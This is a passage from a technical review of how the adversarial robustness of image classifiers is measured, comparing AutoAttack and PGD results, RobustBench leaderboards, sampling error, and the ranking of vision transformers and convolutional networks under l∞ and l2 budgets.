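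The second attack therefore uses the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which works on the raw scores (logits) z. For a target class t and a correct class y, it is

DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2),

where z₁, z₃ and z₄ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. With the scores above and the runner-up as target, the loss is −2/3.5 ≈ −0.57, and it stays at −0.57 when all scores grow a hundredfold. APGD runs on this loss against each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. ImageNet has 999 wrong classes, so this covers only the likeliest confusions.

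FAB, the third attack, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, then compares its size with ε. It approximates the boundary between two classes with a flat surface, moves to the nearest point on that surface, and repeats. If the score gap between the classes is m and its gradient is w, the distance to the surface is m/‖w‖₁ under l∞ and m/‖w‖₂ under l2. These are the same dual norms as in the first-order comparison of the two budgets.

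Square, the last one, uses no gradients. It proposes random square-shaped changes, looks at the model's scores and keeps a change if it helps.

| Attack | Under l∞ | Under l2 |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | Sign step, clip each value | Normalised gradient step, rescale |
| APGD, targeted DLR | Sign step, clip each value | Normalised gradient step, rescale |
| FAB, targeted | Shortest route changes all values by about the same amount | Shortest route follows the gradient of the score gap |
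| Square | Sets a square to +ε or −ε in each colour channel | Moves part of the budget from one square to another |

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The software runs the attacks in order and gives each one only the images on which the earlier attacks failed, so the final score can't exceed the score under any single attack. A CIFAR-10 example from Croce and colleagues uses 50 images and runs only APGD, first with cross-entropy and then with an untargeted DLR loss. The model labels 46 of the 50 correctly. The first run fools it on 19 of these and the second on one more, which leaves 26 images and a robust accuracy of 52%, compared with 58% under ordinary PGD.

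The standard version of AutoAttack takes far more computation than 20-step PGD. It uses about 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 Square queries on each image that the model still classifies correctly after every attack.

### What a stronger attack does to the score

Mo and colleagues tested their ViT-B against PGD with 20 steps (PGD-20) and 100 steps (PGD-100), AutoAttack, and CW-20, which runs 20 steps of PGD on the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the wrong classes. They ran the same attacks on a ViT-B with plain adversarial training and on two versions of Swin-B, a transformer that computes attention within local windows. All figures are percentages at l∞ 4/255.

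| Model | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | CW-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, modified training | 69.10 | 37.96 | 37.52 | 38.92 | 34.62 |
| ViT-B, plain training | 62.34 | 33.18 | 32.93 | 32.02 | 28.81 |
| Swin-B, modified training | 74.36 | 41.37 | 40.87 | 43.16 | 38.61 |
| Swin-B, plain training | 73.33 | 40.72 | 40.30 | 42.31 | 37.91 |

Increasing PGD from 20 to 100 steps lowers the first model's robust accuracy by only 0.44 points, and AutoAttack lowers it by another 2.90. The small drop from PGD-20 to PGD-100 shows that extra steps add little with this loss and step rule, but doesn't show that PGD has found nearly all the adversarial examples.

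The gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy varies by model, so subtracting a standard correction from PGD scores won't work. Between PGD-20 and AutoAttack, the gap is 4.37 points for the plainly trained ViT-B and about 2.8 for both Swin-B models. CW-20 is stronger than PGD-20 against the plain ViT-B but weaker against the other three models. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) also reports varying gaps. Switching from PGD-100 to AutoAttack lowers measured accuracy by 4.3 points for a robust ResNet-101, 2.5 for a ViT-B, and 1.6 for each of two larger models.

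### Using the same attack in both norms

These gaps are large enough to reverse a comparison between l∞ and l2. Suppose Mo and colleagues' ViT-B scored 36% under AutoAttack at an l2 budget of 2. That budget would look about two points harsher than l∞ 4/255 if the l∞ accuracy came from PGD-20 (37.96%), but more than one point milder if it came from AutoAttack (34.62%). Only the second comparison uses the same attack for both norms, and even then both figures are upper bounds that may overestimate true robust accuracy by different amounts.

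Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) use a stricter rule in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, ranking models only when the task, norm, radius, attack settings and test images all match. They make no claims across norms, and they treat neither 50-step PGD nor AutoAttack as ground truth. Under their rule, one can still ask whether a group of models ranks in the same order under l∞ and l2, because each ranking stays within one norm.

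The denominator of robust accuracy can also differ between papers. Wang, Luo and colleagues run their PGD tests only on images that every model classifies correctly, so clean accuracy starts at 100%. Mo and colleagues' ViT-B scores 37.96% under PGD-20, but it would score 54.9% if they counted only the images it labels correctly before the attack.

### The RobustBench protocol and its ImageNet list

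RobustBench, from Croce and colleagues, removes most of these differences for one threat model by running the full AutoAttack at l∞ 4/255 on 5,000 ImageNet validation images. They generally accept only models that have useful gradients with respect to the input, return the same output every time for a given input and don't run an optimisation while classifying. Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust.

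RobustBench's ImageNet lists cover l∞ and common corruptions such as fog and blur, but not l2. Its only l2 list is for CIFAR-10, at radius 0.5. Anyone who wants l2 results for ImageNet models has to collect them from separate papers and check which attack and test images each paper used.

On 22 May 2026, the l∞ table on the package page had three versions of Swin-L, the large model in the Swin family, at the top:

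| Rank | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swin-L, trained with the MIMIR method | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| 2 | Swin-L, from a 2023 robustness comparison by Liu and colleagues | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| 3 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 58.92% |
| 12 | ViT-B with a convolutional stem, from Singh and colleagues | 76.30% | 54.66% |
| 26 | ViT-B, from Mo and colleagues | 68.38% | 34.40% |

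None of the 30 entries is a ViT-L, and none comes from a paper later than 2024, so the table is less current than its date suggests. The benchmark's code was last changed on 31 March 2025, according to an August 2025 record from Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Better models may well exist that nobody has submitted.

### Gradient masking and the "best known" column

AutoAttack can also fail, because three of its four attacks follow gradients and some defences make the gradient uninformative without removing the harmful perturbations. This is called gradient masking, and the scores multiplied by 100 were a simple case of it. The remedy is an adaptive attack, designed for the particular defence. The CIFAR-10 leaderboard on RobustBench therefore lists both the robust accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest credible result from any attack, labelled "best known".

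*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) shows why the second column is needed. The paper inserts an operation before each activation function in adversarially trained networks. The operation replaces any internal value close to its training-set average with that average. The idea is that small variations around the average carry little information about the label but give an attacker something to exploit. On CIFAR-10 at l∞ 8/255, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 71.07% to 72.08%, a record at the time.

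Within the flattened range, however, the output is constant and its gradient is zero. Amini and colleagues give this as their reason for adding the operation after training. The zero gradient also hinders an attacker, who can get around it by running the real operation in the forward pass and substituting a smooth function when computing the gradient. This technique is called BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation). APGD with BPDA lowered the score to 68.94%, below the 71.07% of the network without MeanSparse. The score of a later version on a stronger network fell from 75.28% to 73.10%, again below the 73.71% of that network without MeanSparse.

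The claimed gain on ImageNet has also disappeared. Amini and colleagues reported 59.64% robust accuracy for a large convolutional network, ConvNeXt-L. The package page now lists 58.22%, with no explanation for the change. This is slightly below the 58.48% for an unmodified ConvNeXt-L.

Other defences on the CIFAR-10 list lost more accuracy. One that adds a neural differential equation to an existing network fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when the evaluators also used perturbations made against the original network. Another, k-Winners-Take-All, fell from 18.50% to 7.40%, largely through 30 restarts of Square. RobustBench marks the AutoAttack results of both as potentially unreliable, but not that of MeanSparse, so an unmarked score can still be too high. To compare norms, evaluators also have to run an adaptive attack under each norm, because a model with only its l∞ score corrected would look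 stronger under l2 than it is.

### Sampling error

A robust accuracy from a subset of images is an estimate. If the images are a random sample, the 95% margin is about

±1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n),

with p the measured accuracy and n the number of images. Near 55% this gives:

| Test images | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 points |
| 50,000 | ±0.4 points |

The samples are small because the attacks take a long time to run. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, AutoAttack took 5.4 hours to attack a Swin-L on 1,000 inputs using one H100, a high-end GPU. At that rate, 5,000 images would take 27 hours, and the full validation set of 50,000 would take more than eleven days.

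The margins explain several small disagreements between published figures. Mo and colleagues report 69.10% clean accuracy for their ViT-B, and RobustBench reports 68.38%. The two evaluations must have used different images, because some scores in Mo and colleagues' table, such as 32.93%, are impossible with RobustBench's 5,000 images, where every score is a multiple of 0.02%. The 50-image example gave 52% for a model that scores 59.53% in the full evaluation, a larger gap but still well within the margin of almost 14 points.

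Reznik and colleagues list Swin-L at 62.3% and ConvNeXt-L at 60.1% under AutoAttack on a random sample of 1,000 images, while the package page lists them at 59.56% and 58.48%. Each difference could be due to chance, but both models did better on the same 1,000 images, which suggests the sample was slightly easy.

Shared luck of this kind matters less when two models face the same images. Their difference then depends only on the images where one succeeds and the other fails. If model A alone is robust on a share b of the images and model B alone on a share c, the difference is b − c, with a margin of

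±1.96 · √((b + c − (b − c)²)/n).

Say A scores 55% and B scores 53% on the same 5,000 images, with only A correct on b = 6% of them and only B correct on c = 4%. The 2-point difference has a margin of ±0.9. With a separate random sample for each model, the margin would be ±2.0, and the difference would be barely distinguishable from chance. The paired formula needs results for each image, but published tables usually give only totals. At the top of the ImageNet list, the gap between 59.68% and 59.56% is six images out of 5,000. Even with pairing, it would be significant only if the two models disagreed on very few others.

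The same method works for one model under two norms. Counting the images that survive only the l∞ attack and those that survive only the l2 attack gives a smaller margin of error. It also shows how many images survive both attacks, which can't be worked out from the two accuracy totals alone. A model with 55% robust accuracy under each budget might withstand both attacks on 55% of the images or on as few as 10%.

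These margins don't account for the error a weak attack introduces. A PGD-20 score measured on 50,000 images has very little sampling error, but it can still overstate robust accuracy by several points.

### Robust accuracy and human categories

Small perturbations matter partly because people ignore them, so high robust accuracy might suggest that a model categorizes images as people do. Reznik and colleagues tested this with four ImageNet models trained against l∞ perturbations of up to 4/255: a ViT-B/16, a Swin-L, a ConvNeXt-L and a ResNet-101. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures to which two of the models confidently assigned different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the same two labels, with ten judging each picture.

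Each model agreed with people about half the time on the pictures made to target it, from 48.6% for ViT-B to 51.3% for ResNet-101. The other participants' majority choice predicted an individual's answer in 85.0% to 86.8% of cases. The models did no better on pictures that all ten people labelled the same way.

The average over the four models had to be 50%, because when two models disagree on a two-way choice, exactly one of them matches the person's answer. The figure therefore counts less against the models than it seems to. The experiment could have found one model that matched people's answers far more often than the others, but it didn't. Reznik and colleagues check that such a result was possible with a simulation in which people's choices follow one model's predictions, and that model then reaches 85.5% to 87.9%.

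The results for pictures aimed at other models are easier to interpret. On these pictures, the four models agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Another seventeen models from RobustBench agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Among the seventeen, models with higher accuracy under PGD-100 did not agree with participants more often, although seventeen models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

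This doesn't contradict the models' robust accuracy, which is measured only within small balls around natural photographs. The generated pictures lie outside those balls, where adversarial training doesn't directly constrain the labels. All the models were trained against l∞ 4/255, so the study doesn't show whether training against l2 would bring a model's categories closer to people's.

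## ViT-B and ViT-L without adversarial training

The first robustness studies of vision transformers, in 2021, attacked publicly available models trained only on unmodified images. Ordinary training protects so little that measured robust accuracy depends heavily on the radius. ViT-L can be clearly more robust than ViT-B at an l∞ radius of 0.25/255, but at the usual ImageNet budgets a strong attack reduces the accuracy of both to almost zero.

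### Accuracy from 0.001 to 4/255

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, attacked ready-made models on 1,000 ImageNet images with 40-step PGD and with AutoAttack. Both attacks used l∞ radii of 0.001, 0.003, 0.005 and 0.01. The ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L models were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection of 14 million images. Each cell below shows percent accuracy under PGD, followed by percent accuracy under AutoAttack.

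| Model | Clean | 0.001 (0.26/255) | 0.003 (0.77/255) | 0.005 (1.3/255) | 0.01 (2.6/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 77.6 | 55.4 / 48.1 | 24.6 / 6.0 | 10.2 / 0.5 | 1.0 / 0.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7 | 48.9 / 39.8 | 14.6 / 5.4 | 6.0 / 0.6 | 0.9 / 0.0 |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.2 | 55.1 / 46.6 | 23.4 / 8.5 | 9.9 / 1.0 | 1.8 / 0.0 |
| ViT-B/16 with SAM | 76.7 | 63.4 / 59.8 | 37.0 / 26.0 | 20.1 / 8.4 | 3.8 / 0.1 |
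| DeiT-B/16 | 81.3 | 46.6 / 20.4 | 14.3 / 0.3 | 6.0 / 0.1 | 0.9 / 0.0 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7 | 42.4 / 15.9 | 8.1 / 0.0 | 2.6 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| SEResNet50 | 75.7 | 35.4 / 21.6 | 4.9 / 0.6 | 0.8 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.0 |

The last two rows are convolutional networks. DeiT-B and the SAM model have the same size and architecture as ViT-B but were trained differently. DeiT relies on heavy data augmentation, and SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation) favours parameters whose neighbours also give a low loss.

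At a radius of 0.001, ViT-L beats ViT-B by 6.2 points under PGD and 6.8 under AutoAttack. With 1,000 images, the AutoAttack gap has a margin of error of about ±4.3 points, even if the two scores are treated as coming from separate samples, so it is unlikely to be chance. At 0.005, the AutoAttack gap is 0.4 points, or four images. At 0.01, neither model classifies any image correctly, and since accuracy can't rise with the radius, the same holds at 4/255. Reznik and colleagues report 49.7% accuracy at 4/255 for an adversarially trained ViT-B/16.

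More parameters don't always improve robust accuracy. ViT-S does better than ViT-B at 0.001 and about as well as ViT-L. This ViT-S has 8 layers and 49 million parameters, compared with 22 million for the usual "small" model. In the DeiT family, AutoAttack accuracy at 0.001 is 23.4% for the tiny model, 30.2% for the small one and 20.4% for the base one.

The choice of attack can affect measured accuracy more than model size does. Swin-L keeps 38.7% accuracy under PGD at 0.001 but only 4.3% under AutoAttack. The gap between the two attacks is much smaller for every adversarially trained model.

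#### What the l∞ results imply for l2

Shao and colleagues ran no l2 attack, but their l∞ results set an upper bound on these models' robust accuracy under l2. An l∞ perturbation of 0.005 on a 224 × 224 image has an l2 norm of at most 0.005 × 388 = 1.94, so every successful AutoAttack perturbation at that radius also fits within an l2 budget of 2. On the same images, robust accuracy at an l2 radius of 2 is therefore at most 0.6% for ViT-B and 1.0% for ViT-L. By the same reasoning, the results at 0.001 give upper bounds of 39.8% and 46.6% for an l2 budget of 0.39. Comparing ordinarily trained models under l2 also requires a radius well below the usual 2 or 3.

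#### Coarse and fine perturbations

Shao and colleagues also used a discrete cosine transform, which expresses an image as a sum of waves, to split each PGD perturbation into coarse and fine patterns. They then added to the image only the lowest frequencies (a 32 × 32 block of the 224 × 224 coefficients) or only the highest (a 192 × 192 block). At a radius of 0.01, the fine patterns alone reduced accuracy to 33.4% for ViT-B and 47.5% for ViT-L, while the coarse patterns alone reduced it to 55.8% for ViT-B and 50.2% for ViT-L.

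ViT-L did better than ViT-B against fine patterns and worse against coarse ones, although it beat ViT-B under the unfiltered attack at the same radius. The two models may differ in what they are sensitive to. Alternatively, the attack on ViT-L may have concentrated more of the perturbation in coarse patterns, because PGD optimised each perturbation as a whole and for each model separately. An attack restricted to one band from the start would distinguish between these explanations.

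### Attacks that look for the smallest perturbation

PGD has a fixed budget, and its result is an accuracy. A minimum-distance attack has no budget. It looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and its result is a distance for each image. FAB, one of AutoAttack's parts, works this way. The best-known example is the l2 attack that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2017, usually called CW. In its untargeted form it minimises

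‖δ‖₂² + c · max(z_y − max over j ≠ y of z_j, 0),

where z_y is the score of the correct class and the z_j are the scores of the others. The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second is positive while the correct class leads and zero once another class catches up. The constant c sets the balance. If it is too small, the attack saves distance and never changes the label, and if it is too large, the attack succeeds with a bigger change than it needs. The program therefore repeats the optimisation with different values of c, lowering c after a success and raising it after a failure, and keeps the shortest successful perturbation.

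Robust accuracy at radius ε is the share of images whose distance exceeds ε, so a list of distances gives the whole curve of robust accuracy against radius. Suppose a model classifies five images correctly and the attack finds distances of 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.6 and 2.4. Its robust accuracy is 80% at l2 0.5, 40% at l2 1 and 20% at l2 2. A second model with distances of 0.1, 0.2, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5 has 60%, 60% and 0% at the same radii. The first model has the higher mean distance (1.16 against 0.86) but the lower median (0.9 against 1.2), so a single average can't replace the curve. As with PGD, the curve is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

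The success rate of a CW attack without a budget reveals little about robustness, because some perturbation always works. A rate below 100% mostly means that the optimiser stopped too early. The name is also confusing, because many papers use "CW" for PGD with a similar loss and a fixed budget, as in the CW-20 test by Mo and colleagues.

Papers also disagree about what a large perturbation norm means. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, count a larger norm as a sign of robustness. *Protego* (2025), which tests ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32 and the tiny DeiT, treats the tiny model's higher norms and higher attack success rate as signs of weakness. For a minimum-distance attack that has converged, a larger norm does indicate robustness. For a fixed-budget attack, neither interpretation is right, because the norm mainly reflects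 how much of the budget the attack used.

### Base and large models under l1, l2 and l∞

Aldahdooh and colleagues attacked the same ViT-B and ViT-L under several norms, which few early studies did. They compared ten models on 1,000 ImageNet images that all ten classified correctly. The models included a ResNet50, a ResNeXt50, and several hybrids, which add convolutions or other local processing to a transformer.

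| Attack | ViT-B and ViT-L | Compared with the ResNets |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, l1 400 | ViT-L more robust | ViT-L more robust |
| PGD, l2 2 | Not ranked against each other | Both more robust |
| CW, l2, no budget | ViT-L more robust | ViT-L more robust |
| PGD, l∞ 1/255 | ViT-L more robust | ViT-L about equal, ViT-B less robust |
| FGSM, l∞ 1/255 | ViT-L more robust | ViT-L more robust, ViT-B less robust |
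| PGD, l∞ 4/255 | 98.8% error for ViT-L, 99.5% for ViT-B | 98.4% and 98.7% error |

FGSM (the fast gradient sign method) is a one-step attack that moves every value by the full radius. Aldahdooh and colleagues never rank ViT-B ahead of ViT-L in this comparison, so their results give no sign that the order of these two models depends on the norm. Other rankings do change with the norm. The ResNets are more robust than ViT-B under l∞ PGD but less robust under l2 PGD. ViT-S ranks first under l∞ PGD, but the hybrids do under l2 PGD.

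These changes in order are weak evidence because the PGD attacks were weak. They took ten steps, each a tenth of the radius, while the usual step is two and a half times as large. Starting from the original image, they could reach the edge of the l2 ball only if every gradient pointed the same way. If the gradients were all at right angles to one another, the attack would get only about a third of the way. Under l∞, any pixel value whose gradient changed sign during the attack would end up changed by less than the maximum allowed.

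The upper bounds from AutoAttack make the l2 ranking look even less reliable. In Shao and colleagues' tests at l∞ 0.005, AutoAttack caused two of the same hybrids, T2T-ViT-14 and T2T-ViT-24, to misclassify every image, and those perturbations fit inside an l2 budget of 2. Unless the two studies used very different weights, a strong attack at l2 2 would have reduced the hybrids' robust accuracy to zero. Either the reported differences amount to a few images, or the ten-step attack missed many adversarial perturbations.

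The two studies may have used different weights for the plain transformers. Aldahdooh and colleagues list clean accuracies of 81.8% for ViT-B and 83.1% for ViT-L, compared with 75.7% and 79.2% in the other study. Different preprocessing could also explain the gap.

The CW result has a similar problem. The attack succeeded less often on ViT-L than on the other models, but Aldahdooh and colleagues gave it only ten steps per trial, so ViT-L may just have needed more steps. The larger distances they found for the plain transformers, including ViT-L, are more relevant, although ten steps may be too few to find the shortest perturbation for any model.

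Under the ten-step attack at l∞ 4/255, ViT-B still classified 5 of the 1,000 images correctly, ViT-L 12 and the ResNeXt50 16. These differences are too small to rank the architectures.

### Model size and pre-training data

ViT-L's advantage may depend on how much data it was trained on. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) compared models trained only on ImageNet-1K with models trained first on ImageNet-21k or JFT-300M, a Google collection of 300 million images, and then on ImageNet-1K. They attacked 1,000 images with an l∞ budget of 1/255, using either one FGSM step or eight PGD steps.

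| Pre-training data | ViT-B/16 clean | FGSM | PGD | ViT-L/16 clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K only | 77.8 | 30.6 | 14.3 | 75.4 | 27.8 | 13.0 |
| ImageNet-21k | 83.4 | 31.3 | 10.3 | 85.3 | 40.5 | 16.2 |
| JFT-300M | 85.6 | 22.9 | 5.4 | 86.4 | 43.2 | 19.7 |

Under PGD, ViT-L is 1.3 points less accurate than ViT-B without extra data, a difference within sampling error. It is 5.9 points more accurate after pre-training on ImageNet-21k and 14.3 points more accurate after JFT-300M. Bhojanapalli and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to be more robust and that more pre-training data improves adversarial robustness. The second conclusion fits ViT-L/16 but not ViT-B/16, whose PGD accuracy falls from 14.3% to 5.4% as its clean accuracy rises by almost eight points. Much of ViT-L's growing lead therefore comes from ViT-B getting worse. The base model with 32-pixel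 patches also declines, from 17.2% to 9.5%.

The PGD attack has the same weakness as the ten-step one, since its eight steps of one-eighth of the radius can only just reach the cap. However, the ImageNet-21k figures agree well with the 40-step PGD results from Shao and colleagues. At 1/255, ViT-B's 10.3% falls between their 14.6% at 0.77/255 and 6.0% at 1.3/255, and ViT-L's 16.2% falls between their 23.4% and 9.9%. The comparison is only rough because most of the models in the pre-training study took images of 384 × 384 pixels, where a full l∞ change of 1/255 has an l2 norm of 2.6 instead of 1.5.

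The gap between ViT-B and ViT-L is widest in the JFT comparison, which none of these studies has repeated with AutoAttack. Part of that gap could therefore reflect how hard each model is to fool with a short attack.

### Transformers and convolutional networks

Shao and colleagues' conclusion that vision transformers are more robust than convolutional networks fits some training recipes much better than others. Under AutoAttack at l∞ 0.001, ViT-B scores 39.8%, compared with 21.6% for SEResNet50, the best convolutional network in the study. But DeiT-B scores only 20.4% and Swin-L 4.3%. Models with ViT-B's layout range from 20.4% to 59.8% depending on how they were trained, a spread more than twice ViT-B's lead over SEResNet50.

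Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared each transformer with a paired ResNet. Under PGD at 1/255, ViT-B/16 had 14.3% accuracy and its ResNet 2.0% when both were trained only on ImageNet-1K. With ImageNet-21k pre-training, the two were nearly equal, at 10.3% for the ViT and 10.5% for the ResNet. With JFT-300M pre-training, the ResNet was more accurate, at 8.1% against 5.4%. Under FGSM, the ResNet was more accurate after pre-training on either dataset. They describe the two families as equally vulnerable to PGD, which fits the pre-trained models better than those trained only on ImageNet-1K.

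For l2, Shao and colleagues certified robustness instead of testing it with an attack. They added random noise to many copies of each image, passed the copies through a denoising network and took the most frequent predicted label. This gives a radius within which, with high probability, the label can't change. At an l2 radius of 0.5, the method certified 39.7% of images for ViT-S/16 and 26.8% for ResNet50. The guarantee covers the denoiser and classifier together, and the denoiser worked less well with the ResNets. Accuracy on noisy images was 64.8% for the ViT-S system and 47.8% for the ResNet50 system, so part of the certified gap may come from the denoiser. The test didn't include ViT-B or ViT-L.

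Adversarial training makes a comparison at l∞ 4/255 meaningful again. In *EasyRobust* (2025), a toolkit for training robust vision models, ViT-S/16 scores 4.3 points higher than the similarly sized ResNet50 under AutoAttack. But the toolkit's ResNet50 also beats ResNet50s from two earlier training methods by 6.3 and 8.7 points, and its ViT-S beats an earlier ViT-S by 3.7. Transformers have an advantage in this comparison, but the training method can make as much difference as the architecture.

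### Newer studies of ordinarily trained models

Some newer work tests ordinarily trained models at small radii. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) attacks transformers and ResNets with PGD at l∞ radii of 0.25 and 1 and an l2 radius of 0.5. The l∞ radii must be in units of 1/255, since a change of 1 on the 0–1 scale could turn any image into any other. If the l2 radius is on the 0–1 scale and the images are 224 pixels wide, the l2 ball contains the l∞ ball of radius 0.25/255, so the l2 budget is at least as harsh as the smaller l∞ budget for every model.

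The length of training may also matter. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, studied networks that become more robust long after their clean accuracy has levelled off. They link this to a few activations that grow far larger than the rest. When they set the four largest to zero in a tiny vision transformer, the share of predictions that survived an attack fell from 39.8% to 21.9%, compared with 38.8% when they zeroed four at random. Removing the large activations also cut clean accuracy by 12.5 points. The vision transformers were all tiny or small models on small image datasets, so the results can't show whether the effect explains any difference between ViT-B and ViT-L on ImageNet.

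The broadest recent comparison covers 36 models, including base and large versions of ViT, BEiT and DINOv2 (the last two learned largely without labels). Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested them with colour shifts, geometric masks, altered objects, corruptions such as blur, and artistic renderings. They then fitted the attack success rate, the percentage of initially correct images that a model gets wrong after the change:

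success rate = 137.67 − 0.46 log₁₀(training images) − 12.53 log₁₀(parameters).

With the same training data, going from ViT-B (88.3 million parameters) to ViT-L (306.7 million) lowers the predicted success rate by 12.53 × log₁₀(3.47) ≈ 6.8 points. Ten times as much data lowers it by less than half a point. The fit includes many architectures and training methods, and its larger models also tended to have more data, so the effects of model size and data are hard to separate.

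The formula can't predict robust accuracy under l∞ or l2, because none of these attacks uses the model's gradients or has a norm limit. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient attacks to future work. Older pre-training results from Bhojanapalli and colleagues show that robustness to corruptions and robustness to gradient attacks can move in opposite directions. As ViT-B/16's training data grew from ImageNet-1K to JFT-300M, its accuracy on corrupted images rose from 52.2% to 67.7%, while its accuracy under PGD fell by more than half.

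## Base-size models trained for l∞ and tested under l2

Adversarially trained networks, unlike ordinarily trained ones, keep enough accuracy at the usual ImageNet budgets to show how their ranking differs between l∞ and l2. The main evidence comes from Singh and colleagues, who trained only against l∞ = 4/255 and then ran the full AutoAttack at l∞ = 4/255, l2 = 2 and l1 = 75 on the 5,000 validation images from RobustBench. Every model was tested on the same images with the same attacks, so a gap of more than about two points between two models under the same norm is unlikely to be chance.

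Their own base-size models started from networks that could already classify unmodified ImageNet-1K images. They then trained these models adversarially for 50 or 250 epochs, with two attack steps per batch and heavy augmentation, which distorts, blends and partly erases the training images. They also tested models from other groups. Two of these, a Swin-B and a ConvNeXt-B (a convolutional network about as large as ViT-B), come from *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), a benchmark of 55 ImageNet models by Liu, Dong and colleagues.

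### How the order changes

| Model | Trained by | Epochs | Clean | l∞ 4/255 | l2 2 | l1 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | EasyRobust toolkit | 90 | 70.4 | 43.0 | 47.3 | 27.1 |
| ViT-B | Singh and colleagues | 50 | 73.3 | 50.0 | 52.1 | 33.1 |
| ViT-B, convolutional stem | Singh and colleagues | 250 | 76.3 | 54.7 | 56.3 | 32.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Singh and colleagues | 50 | 75.6 | 54.3 | 48.5 | 23.7 |
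| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | Singh and colleagues | 250 | 75.9 | 56.1 | 49.1 | 23.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Liu and colleagues | 300 | 76.0 | 55.8 | 44.7 | 21.2 |
| Swin-B | Liu and colleagues | 300 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 47.9 | 23.9 |

The ConvNeXt-B from Liu and colleagues beats the 50-epoch ViT-B by 5.8 points under l∞ but trails it by 7.5 under l2. It beats the EasyRobust ViT-B by 12.8 points under l∞ but trails it by 2.6 under l2. These pairs differ in training as well as architecture. The two 50-epoch models with patch stems make a fairer comparison because they share a recipe, and their ranking also reverses, with ConvNeXt-B ahead by 4.3 points under l∞ and ViT-B ahead by 3.6 under l2.

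Singh and colleagues report all three norms for thirteen large models. The rank correlation between the l∞ and l2 scores is about 0.24, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Several of the thirteen are variants of one another, so the figure is rough, but an l∞ leaderboard would be little help in choosing a model for l2 robustness.

A model can still score high under both norms. The ViT-B with a convolutional stem, trained for 250 epochs, has the best l2 result of the thirteen models and is only 1.6 points below the best l∞ result. Singh and colleagues see no clear winner between ConvNeXt and ViT, since ConvNeXt does best under the norm used in training and ViT does best under the others.

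### A higher l2 score does not mean greater robustness to l2

The 50-epoch ViT-B scores 52.1% under l2 at radius 2 and 50.0% under l∞ at radius 4/255. These radii are conventions, so the higher l2 score doesn't show that the model is more robust to l2 than to l∞. As the l2 radius grows from zero, the model's true l2 accuracy falls from 73.3%. By radius 6.09, the l2 ball contains the whole l∞ ball, so the true l2 accuracy can't exceed the true l∞ accuracy, and the two must be equal at some radius in between.

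The l2 radius at which robust accuracy equals that under l∞ 4/255 is above 2 for this ViT-B and below 2 for the ConvNeXt-B from Liu and colleagues. Choosing a different l2 radius could therefore reverse which of a model's two scores is higher, but no single l2 radius is as severe as l∞ 4/255 for both models.

### The ResNet-50 and ViT-S pair

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that earlier studies had compared small convolutional networks with much larger transformers. They instead compared a ResNet-50 (25 million parameters) with DeiT-S (22 million), which has the ViT-S architecture, and trained both for 100 epochs with a one-step attack at l∞ 4/255. Under AutoAttack, the ResNet-50 reached 26.4% with its usual activation function, ReLU, and 35.51% with GELU, the smoother function that transformers use. DeiT-S reached 35.50%. They concluded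 that transformers are no more robust than convolutional networks.

The conclusion doesn't extend to l2. Croce and Hein (2022) attacked the same two models under several other threat models in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, and Singh and colleagues later tested both models on more images.

| Attack | Test images | ResNet-50 | ViT-S | ViT-S lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
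| l∞ 4/255 | 50,000 | 35.5 | 35.5 | 0.0 |
| l∞ 4/255 | 5,000 | 35.5 | 36.6 | 1.0 |
| l∞ 4/255 | 1,000 | 36.7 | 35.6 | −1.1 |
| l2 2 | 5,000 | 18.2 | 41.4 | 23.2 |
| l2 2 | 1,000 | 15.4 | 40.1 | 24.7 |
| l1 75 | 5,000 | 3.9 | 21.8 | 17.9 |
| Any change to 100 pixels | 1,000 | 5.7 | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Any change to one 16 × 16 patch | 1,000 | 14.5 | 21.4 | 6.9 |
| Any change to a 2-pixel frame | 1,000 | 19.7 | 25.8 | 6.1 |

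ResNet-50 and ViT-S are about tied under l∞, and which one scores higher depends on the sample. Under l2, ViT-S leads by 23 to 25 points, far outside sampling error. When the attack changes from l∞ to l2, ResNet-50's accuracy falls by about half, while ViT-S's rises by about five points.

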